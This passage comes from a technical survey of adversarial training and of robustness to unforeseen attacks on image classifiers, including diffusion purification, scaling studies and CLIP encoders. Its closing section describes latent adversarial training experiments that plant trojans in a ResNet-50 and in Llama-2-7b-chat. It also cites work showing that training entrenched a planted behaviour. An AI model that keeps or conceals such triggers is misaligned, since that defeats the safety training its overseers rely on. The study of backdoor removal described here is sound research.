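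The choice of network for measuring distance also matters, because attackers can fool that network. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaces the LPIPS distance with a version hardened against attack, and finds that PAT on CIFAR-10 is "highly vulnerable" to attacks bounded by the new distance. The same numerical budget may allow more visible changes under one distance than under the other, so some of this vulnerability may come from larger changes to the images. Still, the result shows that training against one learned distance does not guarantee robustness to attacks bounded by another, even when both are meant to measure the same thing.

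LPIPS may not even be the main reason PAT works. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, kept the penalty form of the attack but replaced LPIPS with plain L2 length:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

They report that average accuracy against unseen attacks then rose further, to 5.9 points above comparable methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points above on ImageNet-100. PGD changes nearly every image by the same L2 distance. With a penalty, the change is large where the classifier is confident and right, and close to zero where it is confident and wrong. They also object that LPIPS responds mostly to the main subject of the picture, so an attack bounded by it tends to alter the background.

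Azizmalayeri and Rohban back this with an argument from calculus. At the solution, λ equals the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the L2 budget, so fixing λ keeps the loss from jumping when the budget changes a little. The argument applies only to attacks whose L2 length is close to that used in training, so it doesn't explain robustness to a warp that moves many sharp edges and has a far larger L2 length.

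### A bound on the extra loss

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal asked when low loss in training guarantees low loss under a stronger attack. They write S for the perturbation set the learner trains on and T for the attacker's set, which contains all of S and more. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same image, averaged over images:

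$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\right]$$

If an attacker can move the features a long way, the variation is high. Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses of the network f over the two sets. The main theorem states that

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where σ limits how fast the class scores can change as the features move, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores move. The reasoning is short. The worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T, so their features are at most the variation apart. Their scores can then differ by at most σ times that distance, and their losses by at most ρσ times it. If both constants are 1 and the average variation is 0.4, the attacker's larger set can add at most 0.4 to the loss.

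The learner can't compute V(h,T) because T is unknown. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore assume an expansion function s, which uses variation on the training set S to bound variation on T. It must be increasing, approach zero as the variation on S does, and satisfy s(V(h,S)) ≥ V(h,T) for every feature extractor the network could learn. When such a function exists, the extra loss is at most ρσ·s(V(h,S)), and the learner can reduce this bound without knowing T.

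A suitable function provably exists for linear feature extractors and changes measured by pixel norms, provided that the extractor doesn't stretch some directions enormously more than others. For example, suppose the learner trains on L2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and the attacker may also use L∞ changes of up to 8/255. The L∞ changes have an L2 length of at most 1.74, so a linear extractor's features can vary at most about 3.5 times as much over the attacker's set as over the learner's.

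Nonlinear features can break the assumption. For example, a feature might be 1 if an MNIST pixel is brighter than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. L∞ noise of up to 0.3 never changes this feature on a digit made of pure black and white, so its variation under that noise is zero. An attacker who can turn a few black pixels white can change it. No expansion function can map zero to a positive number, so low variation in training does not guarantee low variation under the new attack. The thresholds that L∞ training produced in real MNIST networks are a milder case of this problem.

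Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal measured variation on 315 saved copies of ResNet-18 networks for each training norm. In all four pairs of L∞ and L2 sets they examined, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over the larger set. They did not plot the same relationship for warping or recolouring. They warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

### Penalising variation

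The bound suggests training a network to keep its variation low. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal add it to the usual objective as a penalty:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second uses PGD to search for two altered versions of the image whose features are as far apart as possible. In the main experiments, h is the whole network, so the penalty acts on the class scores. The two terms conflict, because a network that gave every image the same scores would have no variation but could not tell the classes apart.

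The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for ResNet-18 models trained against attacks in one norm and tested against those attacks combined with stronger ones. The union covers the training attack, L∞ changes of up to 12/255, L2 changes of up to 1, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | With StAdv added | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
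| L2 with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The penalty greatly improved robustness to StAdv and slightly improved robustness to the training attack. The union accuracies are less impressive than the increases suggest, since guessing would score 10%. In the L∞ case, the penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. The results are more convincing on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where adding the penalty to L∞ training raised union accuracy from 25.7% to 31.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.6 points.

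For the CIFAR-10 model trained at a budget of 1, adding the penalty to PAT raised union accuracy only slightly, from 27.8% to 28.8%. It helped much more inside PAT's own perturbation set, where accuracy under LPA rose from 9.8% to 30.8%. At a training budget of 0.5, the penalty raised PAT's union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%.

### Tests with visible distortions

The 2023 ImageNet-UA attacks are a harder test of PAT because many of them visibly alter the image with snow, wood rings or coloured polygons, and so fall outside the set of barely noticeable changes. Kaufmann and colleagues ran them on ResNet-50 models trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The figures are percentages.

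| Training | Unaltered images | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L∞ (8/255) | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| L2 (4,800 on the 0–255 scale) | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PAT with variation penalty | 69.4 | 29.5 |

Their text gives 22.6% for the best model trained on a pixel norm, but their table lists an L2-trained model at 25.0%, so PAT's gain over norm-based training is either 3.6 or 1.2 points. On the five attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues chose, PAT beat L2 training by an average of about seven points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different L2-trained models, but PAT's advantage appears to shrink when the test attacks are less like those used in its training. On unaltered images, PAT was 3.4 points more accurate than the L2-trained model that scored 25.0%.

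The variation penalty raised UA2 by another 3.3 points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.6 points. Even with both methods combined, the model misclassified about 70% of attacked images on average, although people could name the object in most attacked images.

Ordinary data augmentation can produce gains of this size or larger without any new theory. PixMix blends training images with fractals and other intricate patterns. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with the TRADES variant of adversarial training. At an L∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. At 8/255, UA2 rose from 41.4% to 47.4% and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix alone scored only 15.0% on a smaller network, so it doesn't replace adversarial training.

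Most of the other methods in this section trade accuracy on unaltered images for robustness, but PixMix improved both. Like PixMix, several of the test attacks lay patterns over the image, so some of the gain may come from that resemblance. These results come only from CIFAR-10, so they don't show whether the gain would be as large on full-size photographs.

Meta Noise Generation, a method designed for a known list of attacks, had the highest UA2 in another of their CIFAR-10 comparisons. It trains a second network to produce useful perturbations for joint training on several pixel norms. It scored 51.1%, while the best model trained on a single norm scored 39.8%. The paper's main text instead compares it with an L2-trained model that scored 21.4%, which makes the improvement look much larger than the 11.3 points in the appendix.

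### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also reject an image instead of labelling it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained networks on L∞ attacks to become less confident as the image moves further from the original, and rejected any image on which confidence fell below a threshold. The hope is that confidence stays low on larger changes and other types of perturbation, so that the system rejects these images even if it can't classify them correctly. The researchers tested this on stronger attacks and on attacks limited by other norms, including ones that change only ten pixels.

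Either classifying or rejecting each altered image correctly is an easier goal than classifying them all correctly, and it yields higher scores. Suppose an attacker alters 100 images and the system labels 40 correctly, rejects 50 and mislabels 10. Its robust accuracy in the usual sense is 40%, but only 10% of the images fooled it, and 80% of the answers it gave were right. Laidlaw and colleagues called PAT the first adversarial training method they knew of that generalised to unforeseen attacks without rejecting inputs, so they did not treat it as a direct competitor to methods that reject them.

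Rejection makes sense when someone can examine the rejected images. It is less useful when the attacker only wants an image to go unrecognised, because rejecting the image achieves that.

Testing a system that rejects low-confidence images also requires a different attack. A standard attack that stops as soon as the label is wrong may produce images that the system rejects, so a fair test has to search for images that it labels wrongly with high confidence. The developer must also fix the confidence threshold in advance, using unaltered images, because a strict enough threshold would reject almost every attack along with most unaltered images.

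### Washing out the perturbation with a diffusion model

A defence can leave the classifier alone and clean the image before classification. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie and colleagues used one to build a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the incoming image x with random noise z,

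$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$$

where α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. With enough noise, an altered image and its original become hard to tell apart, so the model should restore both to much the same picture. No part of this requires knowing which perturbation type the attacker chose, and the classifier needs no adversarial training.

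*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that adding too little noise during purification leaves the perturbation in place, while adding too much destroys the content that the classifier needs. An amount that removes faint L∞ perturbations may therefore be too small for adversarial snow or coloured polygons, which are far larger. A diffusion model trained on photographs may also treat snow as part of the scene and restore it.

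Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the face dataset CelebA-HQ. They reported that it "largely outperforms" earlier defences under AutoAttack, StAdv and an attack designed for defences that add randomness. They also named two limitations. Purification time is proportional to the amount of noise and is too long for real-time use. And although DiffPure needs no list of perturbation types, it can't defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

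DiffPure's robustness is hard to measure because it is difficult to attack properly. An attacker needs the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps to find the most harmful change. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: the gradient can vanish or explode, storing the intermediate steps takes a lot of memory, and the noise differs on every run, so a change that succeeds once may fail the next time. Standard attacks were ineffective for these reasons, which is another form of gradient masking. *DiffAttack* presents an attack designed to overcome these obstacles and reports that it succeeds against purification defences.

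Nie and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and computed gradients through the entire purification process. The later attack still succeeded, so the original accuracies overstate the defence's robustness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* re-examined such defences and recommended ways to set up both the defence and the attacks used to test it.

Later methods guide the cleaning process to keep the restored picture close to the input. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) calls this guidance the current focus of research, but notes that the 2023 re-evaluation covered unguided purification and that the guided methods still lacked basic evaluation. Higher scores for guided methods therefore deserve caution until someone has attacked them as thoroughly as the unguided ones. The stronger attacks mostly make small pixel changes,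 so they lower the estimate of DiffPure's robustness to familiar perturbations but do not measure its robustness to most unforeseen ones.

### Updating the model after each new attack

A developer can accept that new perturbation types will appear and update the model each time. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of ad blocking, where advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on earlier ads. The developer can then train the blocker on the new ads, and the advertisers look for another change.

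In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai and colleagues study this process, which they call continual robust training. The developer starts with a model that resists one perturbation type and fine-tunes it when another appears, which may be an unusual one such as the glitch or kaleidoscope attack. This takes far less computation than training a new model on every known type. However, each update can erase earlier robustness, as happened when Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L∞-robust network on L1 attacks alone.

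Dai and colleagues try to prevent this by penalizing how far an attack can move the network's class scores. The logic is the same as for the variation penalty. If the scores barely move under either of two attacks, the losses under those attacks can't differ much, so an update for one is less likely to ruin robustness to the other. The developer can apply the penalty in the first round of training and in later updates. Applying it in the first round matters most for unforeseen perturbations, because it shapes the model before the next type is known.

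Continual training adds no protection against a new perturbation type until the developer notices the attack, collects or reproduces examples and finishes updating the model. Until then, the model has only the robustness that transfers from its earlier training. The delay may be tolerable for an ad blocker, where each failure shows one unwanted ad, but not where a single misclassified image causes serious harm. The attack can also be hard to notice, because a successful adversarial example produces an ordinary-looking label and no error message.

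## Have larger models, more data and pretraining changed the results?

Larger models, more training images and pretraining have all been associated with higher accuracy under perturbation types left out of training. Some modern networks trained without adversarial examples resist these perturbations about as well as adversarially trained networks do, but they still misclassify practically every image under faint adversarial L∞ noise. It is hard to tell what caused the gains, because developers usually change several things at once. On ImageNet-UA, the best model in the 2023 tests still misclassified more than 70% of attacked images on average.

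### Resistance without adversarial training

Pretraining means training a network on a broad task, often with far more images, before fitting it to the labels of interest. Meta's vision transformer DINOv2 learned general image features from 142 million unlabelled images. In 2023 tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, it had the highest UA2 (mean accuracy under the eight held-out attacks), at 27.7%. A smaller vision transformer, ViT-base, reached 25.8% after L∞ training, and an undefended ResNet-50 scored 1.6%.

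The table gives accuracy in percent for five networks. The first three had no adversarial training. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network updated with ideas from transformers, and Swin is a transformer.

| Attack | DINOv2 (ViT-large) | ConvNeXt V2-large | Swin-base | ViT-base, L∞-trained | ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 86.1 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
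| L∞ noise, 4/255 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| JPEG | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 34.4 | 24.6 | 47.2 | 47.9 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 21.4 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 16.1 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 15.5 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 27.1 | 30.2 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 23.1 | 32.0 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
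| **UA2** | **27.7** | **19.2** | **15.2** | **25.8** | **22.3** |

(Another table in the paper lists DINOv2's UA2 as 27.2%, but the eight scores above average 27.7%.)

Both L∞-trained networks beat all three undefended ones on JPEG, wood and snow, but lose to all three on elastic warping, glitch and Gabor noise. DINOv2 leads the L∞-trained ViT-base only because of kaleidoscope attacks. Without them, DINOv2 would average 25.1% and the ViT-base 28.3%.

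ConvNeXt V2 is the clearest example of how a model can lack L∞ robustness and still resist some unforeseen attacks. L∞ changes of 4/255 fooled it on every image, yet its UA2 was nearly twice the 10.0% of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. Among adversarially trained models, however, L∞ robustness and UA2 tend to rise together.

DINOv2's L∞ score of 15.3% overstated its robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain PGD with APGD, a version from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, accuracy fell to 0.8%. A second version, which targets particular wrong labels, lowered it to 0.0%, even at half the budget. The same two attacks lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The PGD results were already suspicious, because raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered DINOv2's accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while it halved the ResNet-50's. Quadrupling the budget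 should lower accuracy much more, unless gradient masking is keeping PGD from finding effective perturbations.

This makes DINOv2's UA2 doubtful too, since all eight attacks use PGD to adjust their controls. The JPEG score is the most suspect because the other undefended networks in the table score 0.0% there. If DINOv2's JPEG accuracy also fell to zero, its UA2 would be 25.9%, level with the L∞-trained ViT-base. Kaufmann and colleagues report the stronger attacks only for pixel noise, so their results don't show how far the other seven scores would fall.

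An attacker without access to a network's weights might use images optimised against a different network. On 1,000 test images built to fool a ResNet-50, an undefended ConvNeXt V2-tiny averaged 67.7% accuracy over the eight attacks and an L∞-trained Swin-small averaged 50.4%. The undefended network also lost less accuracy relative to unaltered images, on which the two scored 82.1% and 71.1%. These attacks seem milder than the main ones, because they left the ResNet-50 with 13.2% accuracy rather than 1.6%.

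### What changed besides pretraining?

DINOv2 differs from the undefended ResNet-50 in architecture, size, training images and learning method, so the 26-point gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Most kinds of improvement can't require extra images, since the Swin-base in the table was trained only on the standard ImageNet set and still scored 15.2%.

Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, accounts for some of the progress. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match, raised the ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 6.1%. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, raised it only to 3.5%, although it greatly reduced error on common corruptions (mCE fell from 76.7 to 65.7). Progress on random distortions is a poor guide to robustness under attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied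 the eight distortions without optimising them, the undefended ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the L2-trained one 43.2%, the reverse of their order under attack.

The two generations of ConvNeXt allow a closer comparison, because each exists in the same sizes. Figures are percentages.

| Weights (millions) | V1: unaltered | V2: unaltered | V1: UA2 | V2: UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
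| 89 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| 198 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 10.6 | 19.1 |

At every size, V2 scored about one point higher than V1 on unaltered images and five to nine points higher on UA2. The smallest V2 network matched a V1 network three times as large. But V2 differs from V1 in two ways. It has a new layer that rescales the network's internal signals, and it is pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The comparison is therefore evidence that the two changes together help, and pretraining probably contributed, though its separate effect wasn't isolated.

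Increasing network size helped in both generations, with diminishing returns. The largest V2 network tested, "huge", had a UA2 of 17.7%, below the 19.1% of the 198-million-weight network. Training on more labelled images did little for V2. The V2-large in the first table appears to be the 198-million-weight network with additional training on a larger ImageNet collection. Compared with the network without that training, its accuracy on unaltered images is 1.5 points higher and its UA2 is 0.1 points higher.

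Surveys of existing models have a similar problem. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the networks trained on labels used at most 14 million images, while those trained to match images to captions used at least 400 million. Any difference between these two groups could come from the amount of data or the training method.

### Generated images on CIFAR-10

Developers can generate extra CIFAR-10 training images with a diffusion model. These images reduce robust overfitting, and Kaufmann and colleagues measured how they affect robustness to perturbation types absent from training. They compared wide residual networks trained on the original 50,000 images with ones trained on a generated set a thousand times larger.

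| Training images | Adversarial training | Unaltered images (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | L2, 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| Original | L∞, 8/255 | 86.1 | 41.5 |
| Original | L∞, 4/255 (TRADES) | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| Generated, 50 million | L2, 0.5 | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| Generated, 50 million | L∞, 4/255 | 92.4 | 51.5 |

Kaufmann and colleagues compare the networks trained with generated images to those in the first two rows, which had training budgets twice as large. The third row, from their PixMix experiment, allows a comparison at an equal L∞ budget. At that budget, training with generated images gives a UA2 14.2 points higher and accuracy on unaltered images 3.1 points higher.

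The smaller budget probably doesn't explain the gain, since reducing the L∞ budget from 8/255 to 4/255 lowered UA2 by about four points in the TRADES experiments on the original images. The training recipe is harder to rule out, because the generated-data networks came from another group, which also averaged the weights over training and softened the labels. The 14-point gain is therefore the combined effect of the generated images and the recipe, though the images probably account for a good part of it. The L2 result is less informative because there is no network trained on the original images at a budget of 0.5 to compare it with.

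A higher average also leaves room for losses on individual types, like those Dai and colleagues found after adding generated images to LPIPS training.

### The first layers of an ImageNet network

Most early ImageNet results came from ResNet-50. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained newer architectures on L∞ attacks of up to 4/255 and tested them on two attack types absent from training, L2 attacks of up to 2 and L1 attacks of up to 75. They also varied the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and turns each into a list of numbers in one step, while a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with small overlapping filters.

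The table shows their accuracy results, in percent, for ConvNeXt-T, a small ConvNeXt, after 50 epochs of adversarial training. "Pretrained" means that adversarial training began from an ordinary ImageNet classifier instead of random weights.

| Starting point and augmentation | Stem | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, basic | Patch | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| Random, basic | Convolutional | 64.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
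| Pretrained, basic | Patch | 69.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 |
| Pretrained, basic | Convolutional | 69.1 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 19.7 |
| Pretrained, heavy | Patch | 71.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| Pretrained, heavy | Convolutional | 69.1 | 47.5 | 47.8 | 24.6 |

In the first two rows, replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one added half a point of L∞ robustness and about ten points against each unseen type. Testing with L∞ attacks alone would have shown almost no difference between the two networks. The advantage almost vanished when both networks started from a pretrained classifier, but returned with heavy augmentation. Heavy augmentation raised L∞, L2 and L1 accuracy with a convolutional stem, but with a patch stem it raised L∞ accuracy by five points and lowered L2 and L1 accuracy by about four points each.

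Pretraining also had mixed effects. It made ConvNeXt-T more robust to every attack, but a small vision transformer with a patch stem gained seven points under L∞ attacks while losing one under L2 and 2.5 under L1. Starting from a classifier pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset brought no further benefit. Singh and colleagues leave open the question of why the stem affects robustness to unseen perturbation types.

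Robustness to unforeseen attacks also varies by architecture. Singh and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer that an earlier group had trained with similar recipes. Their accuracy differed by only about a point under L∞ attacks, but the transformer was more than twice as accurate under L2 attacks and over five times as accurate under L1. Similarly, in the 2023 ImageNet-UA results, the L∞-trained ViT-base and ConvNeXt-base had nearly equal L∞ accuracy, but the ViT-base scored 3.5 points higher on UA2. Earlier estimates of transfer from L∞-trained ResNet-50s may therefore be too low for other networks.

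### A billion captioned images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method called AdvXL to train at a much larger scale. Their largest network has about a billion weights and was trained on DataComp-1B, a dataset of more than a billion images from the web.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the approach of CLIP, a system from OpenAI that matches pictures to text. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and training makes the lists for matching pairs similar. In AdvXL, the attacker alters the picture to spoil the match with its caption, and training updates only the image encoder to restore the match.

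Attacking a billion full-size images would cost too much, so the training has two stages.

1. In the long first stage, the network sees shrunken images and the attacker takes only one or two gradient steps.
2. In the short second stage, the network sees full-size images and the attacker takes three steps.

In a trial on a smaller network, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels on each side cut computation by about three quarters and lowered L∞ robustness by two points.

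The next table compares the largest AdvXL network with the earlier ones. All were trained only on L∞ attacks. The figures are percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the perturbation budgets Singh and colleagues used. The AdvXL row comes from results Wang and colleagues published with their code.

| Network | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.4 | 35.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| ViT-small | 66.6 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
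| ConvNeXt-base, convolutional stem | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ViT-base, convolutional stem | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT-giant (AdvXL) | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

Wang and colleagues report beating the previous records by 11.4 points for L∞, 14.2 for L2 and 12.9 for L1. Accuracy therefore improved at least as much on the unseen types as on the trained one, which is the strongest evidence that scale can help transfer. But L1 accuracy was still 24 points below L∞ accuracy, about the same gap as in the ViT-base.

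Image size makes the L2 and L1 figures harder to interpret. The AdvXL network finished its training on images of 336 by 336 pixels. If the tests also used that size, an L2 budget of 2 was spread over more than twice as many values as at the usual 224 pixels, and allowed each value about as much change as a budget of 1.3 would at 224. The larger size would therefore make the L2 and L1 attacks weaker, but it would make the L∞ attack stronger because the attacker would have more values to change.

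L2 and L1 noise differ less from the L∞ noise used in training than snow, warping or coloured polygons do, but newer evaluations still rely on them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests how architecture, pretraining and training method affect robustness to 23 perturbation types on six datasets. Twelve of the 23 are adversarial, but they consist of AutoAttack's four attacks, each applied under L∞, L2 and L1 limits, so a network trained on L∞ faces only two unseen adversarial types.

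### Can scale finish the job?

For the perturbation type used in training, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far scale could go. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and fitted the resulting loss to a formula of the form

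$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. In the full version, B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The formula is useful at ordinary scales. It indicated that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million weights then beat the previous best, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point with the same amount of computation. With more computation, the best network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

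Even with perfect generated images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. This estimate is at most a rough indication, because the best network it extrapolates from needed only a little over 10²¹ operations.

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why the predicted ceiling on accuracy was below 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. If people would label all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling.

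At the most common CIFAR-10 budget, an attack on a strong network changes or erases the visible class in about 7% of test images, which extends the evidence on excessive invariance beyond MNIST. Preliminary results suggest that attacks used in training can do the same. However, only three raters, all from one team, judged the images. The scaling formula covers only L∞ attacks, so it doesn't predict a ceiling or a rate of progress for unseen perturbation types.

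### Adversarially trained vision-language encoders

Many systems that answer questions about images take their visual input from a CLIP encoder, so its robustness affects them all. Research in 2025 and 2026 has increasingly studied hardened versions of the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares AdvXL encoders with the original CLIP and with versions of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images.

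*Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains on adversarial images from the start of CLIP's pretraining, which takes more compute than fine-tuning an existing encoder. It reports that the resulting model is much more robust than the original CLIP and keeps CLIP's ability to label images from unfamiliar tasks.

Tests on natural variation have been less encouraging. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates vision-language models on classifying images, outlining objects and answering questions about images, using naturally occurring difficult cases. The adversarially fine-tuned CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most of these cases. Adversarially trained classifiers similarly lose accuracy in fog and at low contrast. The lower scores may also reflect a general loss of accuracy from adversarial training, which would affect difficult and easy images alike.

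Models that pair an image encoder with a text encoder, such as CLIP, can also be attacked through their text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder against altered wording and finds that this improves its accuracy in classifying altered text. The image and text encoders were adversarially trained separately, and the paper leaves open whether an attack that optimises image and text together could still succeed.

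## What do these results show about AI systems other than image classifiers?

In experiments on language models and Go programs, adversarial training has worked much as it does in image classifiers. It protects a system well against the attacks it trained on, partly against some other attacks, and hardly at all against others. The image results were therefore a useful warning, but we can't use them to predict how much robustness will transfer in a different kind of system.

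### From pixel noise to unforeseen failures

Training a system on known failures may leave it exposed to failures of another kind. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue this about AI systems in general in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They write that adversarial training and red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail, "empirically struggle to fix failure modes that differ from the attacks used during training". They give norm-limited attacks as an example of what developers search for, and contrast these with failures that appear only after deployment.

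Evidence on the limits of adversarial training also comes from work on language models, including a study by Hubinger and colleagues in which the training entrenched a planted behaviour instead of removing it.

### Perturbing the activations

Casper and colleagues try to close the gap with latent adversarial training. It perturbs a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, instead of its input. Let f be the first part of the network, which turns an input into activations, and g the rest, which turns activations into an output. The objective is

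$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\;L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Latent adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation δ applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. The researchers don't expect a real attacker to change the activations directly. They reason that hidden layers represent an input more compactly and abstractly than raw pixels or words do, so a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger there. Suppose a classifier is vulnerable to a pattern its developer never thought of. Ordinary adversarial training fixes this only if the search finds the pattern or something close to it, while latent training needs only to find activations like those the pattern would cause.

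To test this on images, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a wrong answer tied to a trigger, such as a small patch in the picture. They then fine-tuned the network on clean ImageNet images for one epoch with adversarial changes to the pixels, adversarial changes to the activations, or random changes to the activations. They repeated this at several perturbation budgets and tested saved copies of the network on unaltered images and on 18 held-out attacks from ImageNet-UA.

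At any given accuracy on unaltered images, the copy most resistant to the held-out attacks came from latent training. Measured by the area under a curve through the best copies, latent training improved robustness to these attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Its advantage was also 68% for removing patch trojans, but only 1.5% for removing trojans triggered by natural features.

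The baseline was weak, however. In most runs of ordinary adversarial training, most copies of the network were less robust to the 18 attacks than it had been beforehand, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training improved robustness. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, since some of their copies did improve. One epoch of fine-tuning may also be too little to show how much ordinary adversarial training can help. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several and looking for high performance on both clean and attacked inputs. If they measured robustness with the same 18 attacks, those attacks were not strictly unforeseen.

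The gains on text were smaller. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise passages in which someone is injured. They compared latent training with a baseline that made adversarial changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. Neither method involved training on altered text. On adversarial passages written by people, latent training improved the trade-off only 1.1% more than the baseline did.

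They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a text-generating model, on a mixture of desirable and undesirable examples with eight trojans, then tried to remove the undesirable behavior and the trojans by training on desirable text alone. On the BeaverTails dataset, latent training suppressed harmful text better than the embedding baseline but removed trojans less well. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, the two methods suppressed undesirable text about equally well, and latent training removed trojans better. Every method, including random perturbation, made a trojan more entrenched under some settings. The experiments did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

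### Moving the attack string

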